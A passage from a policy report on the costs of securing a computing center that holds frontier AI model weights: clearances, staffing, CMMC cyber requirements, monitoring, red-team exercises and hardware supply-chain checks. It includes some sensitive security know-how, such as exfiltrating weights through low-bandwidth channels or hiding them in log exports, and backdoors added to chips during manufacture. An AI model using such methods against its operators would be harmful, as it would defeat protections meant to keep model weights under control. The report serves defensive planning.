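| Whole government, high-risk posts, January to March 2026 | 148 | All stages, fastest 90% |
| High-risk posts, April to June 2026 | 82 | Investigation only, all cases |
| High-risk posts, April to June 2026 | 67 | Investigation only, fastest 90% |
| High-risk posts, preliminary decision, April to June 2026 | 24 | Permission to start work before the full decision |

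The 227-day figure comes from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance?* (2026), and the last four rows come from the Performance Accountability Council. The high-risk category includes Top Secret posts and some jobs with no access to classified information. According to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), a preliminary decision lets about 80% of new workers start early, although only about half of agencies supplied data. That decision alone doesn't allow anyone to handle classified material, so it wouldn't be enough for an engineer to enter the hall.

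National laboratories under the Department of Energy use a clearance called Q, which requires the same level of investigation as Top Secret. For the department's contractors, the fastest 90% of cases took an average of 153 days in one month of 2025 and 187 days in another.

GAO checked 42 timeliness statistics for April to June 2024 and found that 36 were wrong, 14 of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors occurred because DCSA dropped the slowest tenth of cases separately for each stage. It should have dropped the tenth with the longest total times and averaged every stage over the remaining cases. The mistake made the stages look faster than they were. At one agency, initiation appeared to take 28 days when the correct average was 36.

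The mistake affected figures from 2020 to 2024, and DCSA says it has since corrected the method. GAO's audit doesn't cover the 2026 figures, which still contain inconsistencies. For the same quarter and method, the Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 67 days for high-risk investigations and its supplement gives 60. The 243-day figure is the best guide for a university because it covers contractor staff, every stage and every case.

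Slow cases matter more to a secure hall than to most employers. If all high-risk investigations average 82 days and the fastest 90% average 67, the slowest tenth must average about 217 days for the investigation alone. The chance that at least one applicant falls into the slowest tenth is about 65% with ten applicants and 95% with 28. A center that needs a full shift before it can open should plan for a year rather than eight months, or hire a few people who already hold clearances.

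### The fee, and who pays it

The government charges $5,890 for a standard Top Secret investigation in fiscal 2026 and $6,361 for priority service, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*. DCSA (2025) kept both prices for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and charges Pentagon customers $6,240 for an investigation with adjudication. Checks abroad, which many academics could need, can add $990. Once a person has a clearance, automated monitoring of records such as arrests and debts (continuous vetting) costs $83 to $95 a year.

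The university does not pay for the investigation. *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, Jones's July 2026 article on a job board for cleared workers, explains that the bill goes to the agency that ordered it. The university's costs are the wages of people waiting for clearance and the work left undone in the meantime.

### Ten people for one pair of chairs

A post staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. A full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours but works about 1,800 after holidays, leave, sickness and training, so one post needs about five people. The two-person rule doubles that to about ten, which matches the earlier estimate for one of the draft SL5 standard's secure zones.

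The table below applies the same calculation to a plausible set of posts for a 5-megawatt hall. The posts are assumptions guided by RAND's call for several armed guards and the draft SL5 standard's rules on custody and escorts.

| Post | When | Hours a year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators with custody of the weights | Always | 17,520 | 10 |
| Three guards | Always | 26,280 | 15 |
| One monitoring analyst | Always | 8,760 | 5 |
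| Two escorts | Office hours | 4,160 | 3 |
| Six engineers, two data reviewers, two security managers | Office hours | – | 10 |
| Total | | | 43 |

Without the guards the total is 28, far below the security team of about 100 in RAND's benchmark for AI companies. A total of 28 is probably near the minimum for a hall that people can enter at any hour. If its rules allow an empty hall, a center could save money by locking the hall at night and letting jobs run with the alarms on. Keeping two operators on duty for ten hours a day, 250 days a year, would take three people instead of ten, but a machine that failed at 8 p.m. would stay down until morning.

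### What cleared people earn

Pay rises with the level of access. ClearanceJobs' *From Secret to TS/SCI to Full Scope Poly* (2026) puts average total compensation in 2025 at $107,439 for people with a Secret clearance, $126,839 for Top Secret, and $139,261 for Top Secret with access to compartmented intelligence. Holders of the Energy Department's clearances averaged $127,155, and workers at intelligence agencies averaged $165,063.

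These gaps don't measure the value of the clearance alone, because the survey doesn't show what the same people would earn without one. Jones's *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth* attributes most of the pay difference between Secret holders and intelligence agency workers to access rather than experience, but a self-reported survey of people in different jobs can't separate the two.

Suppose a university pays an experienced systems engineer $100,000, and payroll taxes, insurance and pension add 35%, for a total cost of $135,000 a year. An engineer with access to compartmented intelligence would cost $188,000 at the survey average, or $53,000 more. A state university with fixed pay grades might struggle to offer that, especially because engineers doing similar work on the open machine would expect the same raise.

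At $188,000 each, the 28 technical and security staff cost about $5.3 million a year. Guards at $100,000 each would bring the payroll to $6.8 million, which is between a quarter and a third of Isambard-AI's yearly running cost, converted at $1.30 to the pound. An ordinary center would already employ the six engineers, so if they can move to the new hall, security adds about $6 million a year. Over five years that is $30 million, several times the added cost of a 5,000-square-foot secure room as estimated by the Army Corps of Engineers' method.

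### What the wait costs

The following sums are for one new hire who needs a Top Secret clearance and whom the university pays throughout the wait.

| Item | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | $5,890 once | Agency |
| Continuous vetting | $83 to $95 a year | Agency |
| Pay and benefits during 243 days | $125,000 once | University |
| Pay and benefits afterwards | $188,000 a year | University |

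Waiting for a clearance costs 21 times as much as the investigation. Even if the university paid for all 43 investigations, the $253,000 total would be under 4% of one year's payroll. A day of this employee's time costs about $515, more than the $471 difference between standard and priority service, so priority is worth buying if it saves even one day. Similarly, Jones finds that when a contractor has an unfilled position that would have been billed at $150 an hour, the lost revenue is about thirty times the fee.

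A new engineer could spend the eight-month wait working on the open machine, so their salary is not necessarily wasted. The university can also avoid most of the expense by submitting the clearance application before the person starts work. Federal rules allow this if both sides have committed in writing and the job begins within 45 days of the clearance. Candidates then wait in their current jobs, though some will accept other offers. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes this kind of queue at the government's cyber defense agency.

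The rules forbid contractors from building up a reserve of cleared employees, so a university can't have fifty people cleared to be sure of having thirty. The government may grant temporary access while a case is pending, but only at its discretion and normally for no more than a year. The agency that controls compartmented intelligence decides separately whether to accept that temporary access.

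Hiring people who already have clearances avoids most of the delay. A new employer can rely on an existing investigation if it is current and covers the necessary level, and the Pentagon takes about two days to accept one from elsewhere in the department. But these candidates expect market pay, which is $53,000 a year above the university scale. Keeping an uncleared engineer on the university scale through the wait costs about $90,000, so sponsoring one is cheaper if the engineer stays on that scale for at least two years. Once cleared, however, the engineer could leave for a job at market pay, and the university would have to start again.

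The timing is manageable if the center starts early. At the March 2026 meeting, industry representatives said facility accreditation takes 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at one organization. Staff who applied when construction ended could therefore be cleared before the hall was accredited. Clearing the university itself, which comes earlier, may be harder to predict because the same representatives complained that DCSA evaluates universities as if they were companies and asked for a process designed for universities.

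### Which current staff could move

Only US citizens can get a full security clearance. In rare cases the government gives a non-citizen limited access to specific material below Top Secret. Permanent residents usually have to hold that status for five years before applying for citizenship, so waiting for staff to naturalize rarely fits a project's schedule. Naturalized citizens are eligible, though ties abroad may lead to extra checks.

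Research centers recruit internationally, so this rule can exclude many of the people who know the machine best. Some citizens will also refuse to move, since they may have accepted a university salary in order to do open research. The table assumes that a center with 20 technical staff has 16 posts to fill (the ten operators and six engineers) and that a quarter of the eligible staff decline.

| Share who are not citizens | Can't get a clearance | Eligible and willing | New recruits needed | Yearly cost of those who can't move |
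|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15 | 1 | – |
| 20% | 4 | 12 | 4 | $0.5 million |
| 40% | 8 | 9 | 7 | $1.1 million |
| 60% | 12 | 6 | 10 | $1.6 million |

The last column is an added cost only if the center has no open machine left for these people to run. The $6.8 million payroll already assumes market pay for the new recruits. At a center that keeps its open machine, citizenship rules therefore slow the project more than they raise the wage bill, because the recruits have to learn an unfamiliar system and the experienced staff can't enter the secure hall to teach them. But a center that moved its nine eligible and willing people into the secure hall would also have to hire replacements for them on the open machine.

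A university might find it cheaper to place the weights at a weapons laboratory, which already has cleared staff, than to recruit its own. However, the university's researchers would have less control over the machine.

### Vetting people privately

A center that holds only privately owned weights doesn't need clearances, and the draft SL5 standard would have it vet its own staff. It could then consider non-citizens and keep more of its team. If a private check took six weeks instead of 243 days, the center would also save about $100,000 in pay for each new hire who would otherwise be on the payroll while waiting for a clearance.

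Private checks are weaker than government ones for reasons besides the lack of intelligence files. The university can't buy investigations from DCSA, which sells them only to other government bodies. Applicants also risk less by lying to the university, because the usual penalty is losing the job, while a false statement on the government's form is a federal crime. Under employment law, the university generally can't reject a permanent resident for not being a citizen unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship, so a center trying to avoid government contracts might need one to hire only citizens.

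It is hard to say how much protection the university would lose. Government vetting approves 98% of applicants, but it may discourage risky candidates from applying, and continuous vetting can catch problems that begin after hiring. A private employer can repeat its own checks but would have more trouble learning of a new arrest in another state.

A mixed arrangement might work better than either system alone. An agency could sponsor the two security managers and the ten operators with custody of the weights, and the university could vet everyone else. Twelve Top Secret investigations would cost the agency about $71,000. These staff would need a genuine reason to see classified information, such as government briefings on threats to the center, because an agency can't clear people just to give a university more confidence in its staff.

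## Network hardening, monitoring and red-teaming: the Pentagon's cost estimates

Shielded walls and cleared staff do little against network intruders, so a center also has to harden its computers, monitor them around the clock and pay people to test them by attacking them. The most detailed official cost estimates for this work come from the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US Defense Department's program for checking how well its contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The department designed the top level, Level 3, to counter state-backed hackers and similar groups. It estimates that Level 3 costs a larger organization $21.1 million to set up and $4.12 million a year to maintain, and a small organization $2.7 million to set up and $490,000 a year to maintain.

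### What Level 3 adds

The final rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), has three levels.

| Level | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The organization itself, every year |
| 2 | 110 requirements from the NIST publication SP 800-171 | The organization itself or a private assessor, every three years |
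| 3 | The same 110, plus 24 from a supplement, SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years |

Level 2 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as controlling who can log in and keeping records of what they do. An organization needs a Level 2 certificate from a private assessor before it can apply for Level 3.

Three of the 24 additions account for much of the continuing work. The first is a security operations center, a team that watches the network for intrusions around the clock, though some of its staff may be remote or on call. The second is threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders that the alarms have missed. The third is penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the organization's systems, and it is required at least once a year.

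An organization can pass conditionally with 80% of the points, which means 20 of the 24 additions, as long as it meets certain critical ones. It then has 180 days to finish the rest.

### The official figures

The Department of Defense itemizes the costs for small organizations in the rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig summarizes the matching figures for larger ones in *Recapping CMMC Level 3 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Potomac Officers Club's *DoD Releases Cost Projections for CMMC 2.0 Implementation* makes clear that a single large organization would pay the $21.1 million, although Greenberg Traurig's wording could suggest that it is a total for the whole defense industry.

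| Cost of Level 3 | Small organization | Larger organization |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the new measures, once | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Maintaining them, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |
| Government assessment, every three years | $7,174 | $36,308 |
| Formal statement of compliance, each year | $1,876 | $2,712 |
| Total for the first three years | $4.2 million | $33.5 million |

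The assessment and the yearly statements make up about 0.3% of the three-year total for a small organization and 0.1% for a larger one. Almost all the money goes to the protections. The set-up cost covers hardware, software and the labor to install them, and the yearly cost covers recurring fees and the labor to keep the technology current.

The department's own experts produced these averages, with some input from public comments. They assumed that every organization passes on the first attempt, and that small organizations have simpler networks and hire outside firms to run them. Several commenters on the rule thought the estimates were too low.

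The yearly estimate of $490,000 for small organizations looks low. The department prices an in-house computer specialist at $86.24 an hour, including overheads. Keeping one specialist on watch around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, would cost about $755,000, roughly 50% more than the whole estimate. A small organization could stay within the estimate only by relying on on-call staff or sharing an outside service with other customers. The larger organization's $4.12 million would pay for five people on watch at all times, with a little left over.

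### Which figure fits a research center

A university is not a small business, so its costs would officially fall in the larger category. But the department acknowledges that cost depends on the network's size and complexity, and a protected hall could be simpler than a small manufacturer's offices. A hall that only runs finished models, with fixed software and a few terminals, is close to the small-business category. It is closer to the larger category if several hundred researchers bring their own code and data.

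A figure between the two may be the most useful for planning. If a center's costs are about 2.8 times a small organization's, and the larger organization's are about 2.8 times the center's, Level 3 would cost about $7.5 million to set up and $1.4 million a year to maintain. These figures are only a rough midpoint of a very wide range. The setup cost is about 3% of the cost of Isambard-AI's equipment and buildings, and maintenance is 5% to 6% of its yearly running cost.

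The center should also not add the whole $1.4 million to the secure hall's estimated payroll. That payroll already includes one monitoring analyst on duty at all hours, and some of the yearly Level 3 cost is for the same work.

### The 110 requirements that come first

The largest omission from the official estimate is the cost of meeting the 110 requirements of Level 2. The department treated that money as already spent because defense contractors have had to follow the requirements since the end of 2017. A center that has never held controlled data for the Pentagon may still face that cost.

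If we assume that each of the 110 requirements takes an average of 40 hours, the work would take 4,400 hours, or about ten months for three full-time people. At the department's hourly rates, that labor would cost about $380,000 with in-house specialists ($86.24) or $1.1 million with outside security specialists ($260.28). New equipment would be extra.

The department expects the Level 2 certification assessment to cost a small organization another $101,752, of which $31,234 goes to the private assessors and the rest to preparing evidence, answering questions and filing results. The US Small Business Administration estimates that third-party certification can cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). That is nearly six times the department's average, but it describes a bad case.

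Universities that do defense research usually limit these costs by keeping controlled data in an enclave, a separately protected part of the network, so that the rules don't apply to the whole campus. They then have to secure and document perhaps a few hundred machines instead of tens of thousands. (These enclaves are much less isolated than the weight enclave in the draft SL5 standard.) Expanding the network may require a new assessment, but adding machines inside the existing boundary does not, so a center that expects to replace its supercomputer in five years should include the space for the next one inside the boundary from the start.

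Even a small enclave produces a lot of paperwork. EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for university technology staff, told the Pentagon that the documentation diverts resources from cybersecurity to compliance. Its members also complained that many of the 110 requirements can be interpreted in widely different ways, so a university could do the work in good faith and still fail because an assessor reads a requirement differently. The association asks for more flexible rules and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). EDUCAUSE has an interest in lighter rules because it represents the institutions that have to pay. But the department's own figures support part of the complaint, since more than two-thirds of its Level 2 assessment cost is for work not done by the assessors.

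Under the middle estimate, a center starting from nothing would spend about $8 million to $9 million on set-up, including the Level 2 labor and certificate.

### Why this is only a floor

In the CMMC rule, the Department of Defense describes an adversary that sounds like a state, with sophisticated expertise, significant resources and the ability to combine hacking, physical entry and deception. The department aims to reduce the risk from such an adversary but does not promise to stop one.

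RAND's benchmark lists these requirements under SL3, and SL4 is the first level meant to stop states. A center with a Level 3 certificate would therefore have completed the groundwork for withstanding a state but little of the remaining work. It would still lack the SL4 protections for the weights themselves, such as isolated storage.

The CMMC estimate is more reliable as a list of minimum protections than as a minimum cost. The department expects a large contractor to spend $21.1 million on 24 of the 134 requirements, but such a contractor may have offices and factories to protect, so a simple computer hall might meet all 134 for less. The $2.7 million estimate for a small organization is a safer minimum, because few centers with a 5-megawatt machine are likely to meet every requirement for less than that.

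Some of the spending would also lose its value if the center later moved to SL5. Many Level 3 measures protect computers connected to the outside world, and an air gap would make part of that equipment redundant. Logging, staff training and incident plans would carry over. A center that already knows it wants an air gap should design for one first and use the Level 3 list to check what is missing.

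### A rollout on hold

The Pentagon has suspended the next stage of CMMC, so a center can't be sure when a government assessor would be available. A contract rule from the Department of Defense (2025) started the program on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments. Mandatory private assessments for Level 2 were to follow a year later, and government assessments for Level 3 about a year after that.

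On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase and gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements Launches 60 Day Review* (2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. GAO puts the department's estimate for the entire program, across the industry, at $4.0 billion to $4.2 billion a year.

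Contractors still have to protect the data during the pause. Program managers may continue to require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The department is also doing its own evaluations against the 110 requirements, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

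The reform may affect how centers prove their security more than how much they spend on it. Davies wants the program to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. If the Pentagon replaced the assessment every three years with continuous checks, a center would save at most tens of thousands of dollars on Level 3 assessments but need better monitoring.

Without the pause, a center might need about 20 months to reach Level 3, with ten for the Level 2 work, two for certification and eight for the 24 additions. Government assessors normally schedule visits three to six months ahead, but this wait can overlap with the last eight months. If they found gaps, the 180-day allowance would bring the total to about 26 months. Either period fits within the three years a conventional hall takes to build.

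However, the assessors have little spare capacity. They had assessed 357 organizations by the time of the final rule, and the department can move urgent cases ahead of others. A university that wanted a Level 3 certificate only to reassure an AI company would probably wait a long time. It could hire a private firm to test the same 24 measures, but it would not get an official certificate that way.

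### The price of watching the network

Continuous monitoring costs about $0.2 million to $2.3 million a year for a single post, depending on who staffs it and for how many hours. The table applies the Department of Defense's hourly rates to four staffing arrangements. It excludes the cost of software, which all four would need.

| Arrangement | Paid hours a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One in-house analyst in office hours, plus 200 hours of on-call help from an outside specialist | 2,280 | $0.23 million |
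| One in-house analyst at all hours | 8,760 | $0.76 million |
| Two in-house analysts at all hours | 17,520 | $1.5 million |
| One outside specialist at all hours | 8,760 | $2.3 million |

The first arrangement might be enough for Level 3, because the requirement allows on-call staff. It is a poor choice against a state, because state hackers can time an attack for a public holiday. The second arrangement needs about five employees, as any round-the-clock post does. At the $188,000 per person used for the secure hall, five people with access to compartmented intelligence would cost about $940,000 a year. The clearance therefore adds roughly a quarter to the department's rate.

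One analyst is also a weak defense, because that person has to notice an alarm, decide whether it is real and start the response alone, possibly at 4 a.m. An insider would need to recruit or distract only one colleague. A second analyst would solve some of these problems, and a full-time threat hunter at the in-house rate would add another $180,000 a year.

Sharing is the cheapest way for ordinary centers to get better coverage. Suppose six universities share an operations center with four analysts on duty at all hours. The staff would cost $3.0 million a year, or about $500,000 per university. That is a third less than each would pay to keep one analyst of its own on duty at all hours, and the shared team might spot an attack on one campus in time to warn the other five. Under the CMMC rule, such a team counts as an outside service provider and doesn't need its own certificate if it isn't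 a cloud service and never handles the controlled data.

Sharing works badly for a hall that holds frontier weights, because analysts elsewhere need a steady supply of its security records. If the hall produced 10 gigabytes of records a day, a 1-megabit-per-second outbound channel would take 22 hours to send them, leaving almost no capacity for the researchers' answers. A month of records would also be six times the 50 gigabytes that RAND allows to leave an isolated SL5 network, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights among them. The center could send short summaries instead, but an intruder who controlled the machines writing them could leave out evidence of the intrusion.

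A center that wants SL5 protection therefore has to put its analysts inside the secure zone and vet them accordingly. It could still use a shared monitoring service for its open machine and office network, where a spy might look for staff to recruit or plans of the building. Bristol's contract with NCC Group is closer to this kind of shared service.

### Paying people to attack the center

In Level 3's yearly penetration test, the testers usually spend only a few weeks looking for weaknesses in an agreed set of systems. Three outside specialists working for four weeks would cost about $125,000 at the department's rate of $260.28 an hour.

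A red-team exercise is closer to a real attack. The team has a goal, such as copying a particular file, and is largely free to choose how to reach it. Most of the staff don't know about the test, so it also shows whether anyone notices the attack. The European Union requires its most important banks to undergo such a test at least every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack. Britain has a similar scheme, CBEST, for financial firms. A team of five working for 12 weeks would cost about $625,000 in labor, or $210,000 a year if the center repeated the exercise every three years.

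Nevo's proposal, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), goes much further for strategically important AI systems. The National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would lead "live-fire" exercises every quarter. Their teams would use previously unknown software flaws, break into buildings, deceive staff and sometimes start with an insider's login. The site would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't reproduce some of these methods.

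The proposal doesn't specify a price or length for each exercise. If quarterly exercises lasted as long as the banks' tests, a center would be under attack for 48 weeks of the year, so the exercises would probably have to be shorter. The last row of the table is based on 20 specialists working for five weeks.

| Exercise | Frequency | Assumed team and length | Each | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
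| Level 3 penetration test | Yearly | 3 people, 4 weeks | $0.12 million | $0.12 million |
| Test on the EU banks' pattern | Every three years | 5 people, 12 weeks | $0.62 million | $0.21 million |
| Government exercises proposed by Nevo | Quarterly | 20 people, 5 weeks | $1.0 million | $4.2 million |

All three rows cover only the attackers' labor. The government would presumably pay for its own exercises, so a university's bill could be much lower than $4.2 million. If the center had to pay, the exercises would cost more than 60% as much as the $6.8 million payroll for its secure hall.

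Finding enough specialists may be harder than finding the money. Running four exercises at each of ten sites would take 160,000 hours of work a year, or about 89 full-time people with skills that the three agencies also need for their own operations. The agencies also risk losing any unknown software flaw they use in a test. After the site repairs the flaw, the manufacturer may repair it everywhere, and the agency could then no longer use it against a foreign government. The agencies would have good reasons to save their best methods for a few national facilities and test a university less often, or with weaker tools.

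A red team testing a limit on outgoing data needs a goal it can reach in the time available. In 12 weeks, a 1-megabit-per-second channel can carry about 900 gigabytes, less than half of a 2-terabyte model. A team that tried to steal the whole model over that channel would fail even if it controlled every machine in the hall. A more useful goal would be to send out 20 gigabytes of dummy weights, 1% of the total, undetected. At a tenth of the channel's capacity, that takes about 18 days. The team could separately try to tamper with the limiter or smuggle out a disk.

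Even if a red team fails completely to break in, the result provides limited reassurance. A $1 million exercise has a tenth of the budget of RAND's SL4 attacker and a thousandth of the SL5 attacker's. Giving the testers an insider's login and the building plans makes up some of the difference by letting them skip months of preparation, but it doesn't reproduce the years that an SL5 attacker might spend placing an employee or altering equipment at a factory.

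Repairs after each exercise could cost more than a small center expects. If repairs to an ordinary machine took two in-house engineers three months full-time, they would cost about $90,000. Fixes inside a weight enclave would also need testing and signing under the draft SL5 standard, and RAND's inference-only design might need new proofs. With four exercises a year, a small center could still be repairing the weaknesses from one when the next began. A yearly exercise by outside specialists, with time to fix what they find, is probably a better starting point for a university. The government could add its own tests if the weights became important enough.

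## Trustworthy hardware: what one center can and cannot buy

A red team working for a few weeks has little chance of finding a flaw that someone built into a chip before delivery. Protection against such flaws depends on how the center buys its hardware, how chip companies design it and how factories make it. Careful buying would add about $3.5 million to the cost of a machine the size of Isambard-AI, by the estimate below, while one US program for secure manufacture costs $3 billion.

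| Task | Price | Time | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful buying and inspection | About $3.5 million per machine | Months, during delivery | One center |
| Chips with stronger protections | Shared through chip prices | About four years for a new feature | Chip companies and their largest customers |
| Secure manufacture | $3 billion for one program | Five years or more | Governments |

### Careful buying and inspection

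IAPS warns that attackers could alter cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and considers parts made in China especially risky. A center therefore has to check its pumps and power supplies as well as its servers.

Under the draft SL5 standard, a center keeps an inventory of its suppliers, ranked by how critical their products are, and buys from approved ones. Its contracts require suppliers to hold their own suppliers to the same security rules. Inspectors use X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis to look for counterfeit or altered parts before first use and periodically afterwards. Staff also test a sample of the AI processors to confirm that their security features work, for example by checking that they reject unsigned software.

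Thiergart and colleagues put no price on these checks. The estimate below uses the Pentagon's hourly rates from the CMMC rule and a machine with 5,448 GPUs, four to a server. The hours, the shipping costs and a price of $40,000 per GPU are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier inventory and background checks | Two in-house specialists for a year | $0.4 million |
| Guarded, sealed shipping | 40 truckloads at $10,000 extra each | $0.4 million |
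| Opening and checking every server | 1,362 servers, 8 in-house hours each | $0.9 million |
| X-rays and electrical tests of a sample | 300 GPUs, 10 outside hours each | $0.8 million |
| Taking some GPUs apart in a laboratory | 20 GPUs destroyed, 40 outside hours each | $1.0 million |
| Total | | $3.5 million |

The total is a little over 1% of what Isambard-AI's equipment and buildings cost. Delay could cost more, because twenty inspectors would need three to four months to open every server. If the whole machine stood idle until they finished, the lost computing time would be worth about $16 million. A center can avoid most of that loss by starting each batch of racks as soon as it passes inspection. It could also send inspectors to the supplier's assembly plant, but it would then rely more on seals and guards during shipping.

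A sample of 300 GPUs is good for catching widespread counterfeits. If 1% of the GPUs were fake, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a spy had altered a single GPU, the sample would have only a 5.5% chance of including it, and the inspectors might still miss the change. An X-ray can reveal an extra component on a circuit board, but an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, and a spy might need to alter very few of them.

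The contract terms may be harder to get than the inspections. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have less leverage because so few companies sell the key AI hardware. IAPS says that the companies building AI data centers plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A $200 million order is 0.1% of $200 billion, so a chip company has little reason to open its suppliers' factories to a university. Ten centers buying together would still account for only 1%.

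The US government's Trusted Foundry program, which approves chip suppliers for sensitive work, could help with some components, but private companies can use it only under a government contract. A national laboratory is therefore better placed than a university without one.

### What today's chips protect

Nvidia already sells some of the protections in the draft SL5 standard, under the name confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and during transmission, but a program normally has to decrypt data to use it. Confidential computing isolates the data while the program is using it, so that even an administrator of the machine can't read it.

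*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on two generations of chips. Each GPU has a secret key fused into it, which serves as its identity. When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, the chip's built-in software. The GPU and a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor then agree on a key for encrypting the traffic between them. Finally, the GPU produces signed evidence of its identity and settings, a step called attestation. An AI company could send encrypted weights to a center and release the decryption key only after checking this evidence.

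Large models have to be split across several GPUs, so it matters how many GPUs the system can protect together. The table combines Nvidia's descriptions with the standard memory sizes of its chips.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Memory in the group | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 8 GPUs | 0.64 terabytes | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200) | 8 GPUs | 1.4 terabytes | Encrypted |
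| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs | 21 terabytes | Encrypted |

The 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples doesn't fit in a protected group of Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. At one byte per parameter instead of two, it would fit in the Blackwell group, with some room left for users' questions. The Rubin system, which protects a whole rack according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, could hold the 2-terabyte version several times over.

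On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the barrier around the GPU's memory and some of the checks on its code depend on protections in the server's main processor (Thiergart et al.). A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could therefore expose weights on the GPU. The draft SL5 standard instead requires the GPU to block access from the rest of the server by itself. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that this is feasible, but it isn't available for centers to buy.

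Nvidia's protection also covers only "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a probe to the connection between the GPU and the server, and excludes sophisticated ones. A state that got a technician into the hall with laboratory equipment might be able to read data inside the chip, where it must be unencrypted during computation. Locked halls and the two-person rule reduce this risk, because the attacker needs time alone with the machine.

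Outsiders can't easily check how well any of this works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of Nvidia's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The study tested whether data stayed protected as it moved between the main processor and the GPU, and its security findings were reported to Nvidia. A center with no chip specialists would have to rely on Nvidia and a few outside studies like this one.

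The protection also doesn't remove the need for trustworthy administrators. Nvidia offers an arrangement for AI companies that run their own servers in someone else's building. The company doesn't have to trust the building's owner with its data, but according to Nvidia's documentation, it does have to trust its own administrators and server software. This could suit a university that hosts a company's model, because the company would vet the administrators and the university would handle power, cooling and physical security. If the university administered the servers itself, a bribed administrator would still be a serious danger.

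Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance with the protection on. For a $260 million machine that lasts five years, a 2% loss wastes about $1 million of computing a year. That is the best case, and a 10% loss would waste $5.2 million. Nvidia also turns off the GPU's performance counters in the fully protected mode, because they could reveal what a program is doing. Engineers use those counters to make code run faster, so they would have to tune it on another machine or in a less protected mode.

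### Waiting for a better chip

Chip companies have to add security features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory, so a center can't get them added to a chip that is already on sale. Nvidia's Grace processor, for example, doesn't support Arm's confidential computing standard. *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, explains that Nvidia locked the design before Arm had finished the standard, because getting Grace to market quickly was more important than waiting.

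Software can add another year or more. Nvidia began selling the H100 in late 2022, but software support for its confidential computing features arrived only in July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. General access followed in February 2024, at least 14 months after the chip went on sale. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes covered protecting one B200 at a time. Its *Supported Platforms* page now lists groups of B200s too.

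The encrypted links took longer. Nvidia removed link encryption from its eight-GPU Hopper systems to improve performance, brought it back with Blackwell, and announced it for a full rack in January 2026. That was more than three years after the first H100s, even though Nvidia was already committed to confidential computing.

For an entirely new feature, such as strong resistance to physical tampering, a plausible schedule is two years from request to tapeout, one year from tapeout to sale, and then 14 months for software. A request in January 2027 would produce a usable chip in early 2031, after the draft SL5 standard's target of 2028 or 2029. A center that wants to meet that target has to choose from chips that are already on sale or in development. The draft lists the timely supply of suitable chips as an open question.

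No single center could sensibly pay to design a new hardware feature. If the design cost $100 million, a center with 5,448 GPUs would pay about $18,000 per GPU, nearly half the assumed price of each GPU. A chip company that sold five million GPUs could recover the same amount by adding $20 to the price of each. The main obstacle is persuading the company that enough customers want the feature.

Common standards would make that easier. An IAPS researcher explained in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that much of the technology for attestation and physical security already exists in some form, but nobody has standardized it, so governments can't require it. A university has the same problem when it writes a tender, because "tamper-resistant" could mean anything from a sticker over a screw to a chip that erases its keys when someone opens the case.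 IAPS wants governments to fund research on protecting AI chips from eavesdropping and on securing hardware supply chains, including through two new program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

### Secure manufacture

Confidential computing relies on the factory making the chip as designed. Someone who can alter a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses the memory barrier, the encryption and the attestation. Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them, so it doesn't directly control every step of production.

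The best public price for tackling this problem is the $3 billion for the US government's Secure Enclave program, which is unrelated to the weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard. In September 2024, Albon reported in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* that the program would create the capability to produce advanced chips for the military's particular needs. The award went to Intel, which has its own factories in the United States.

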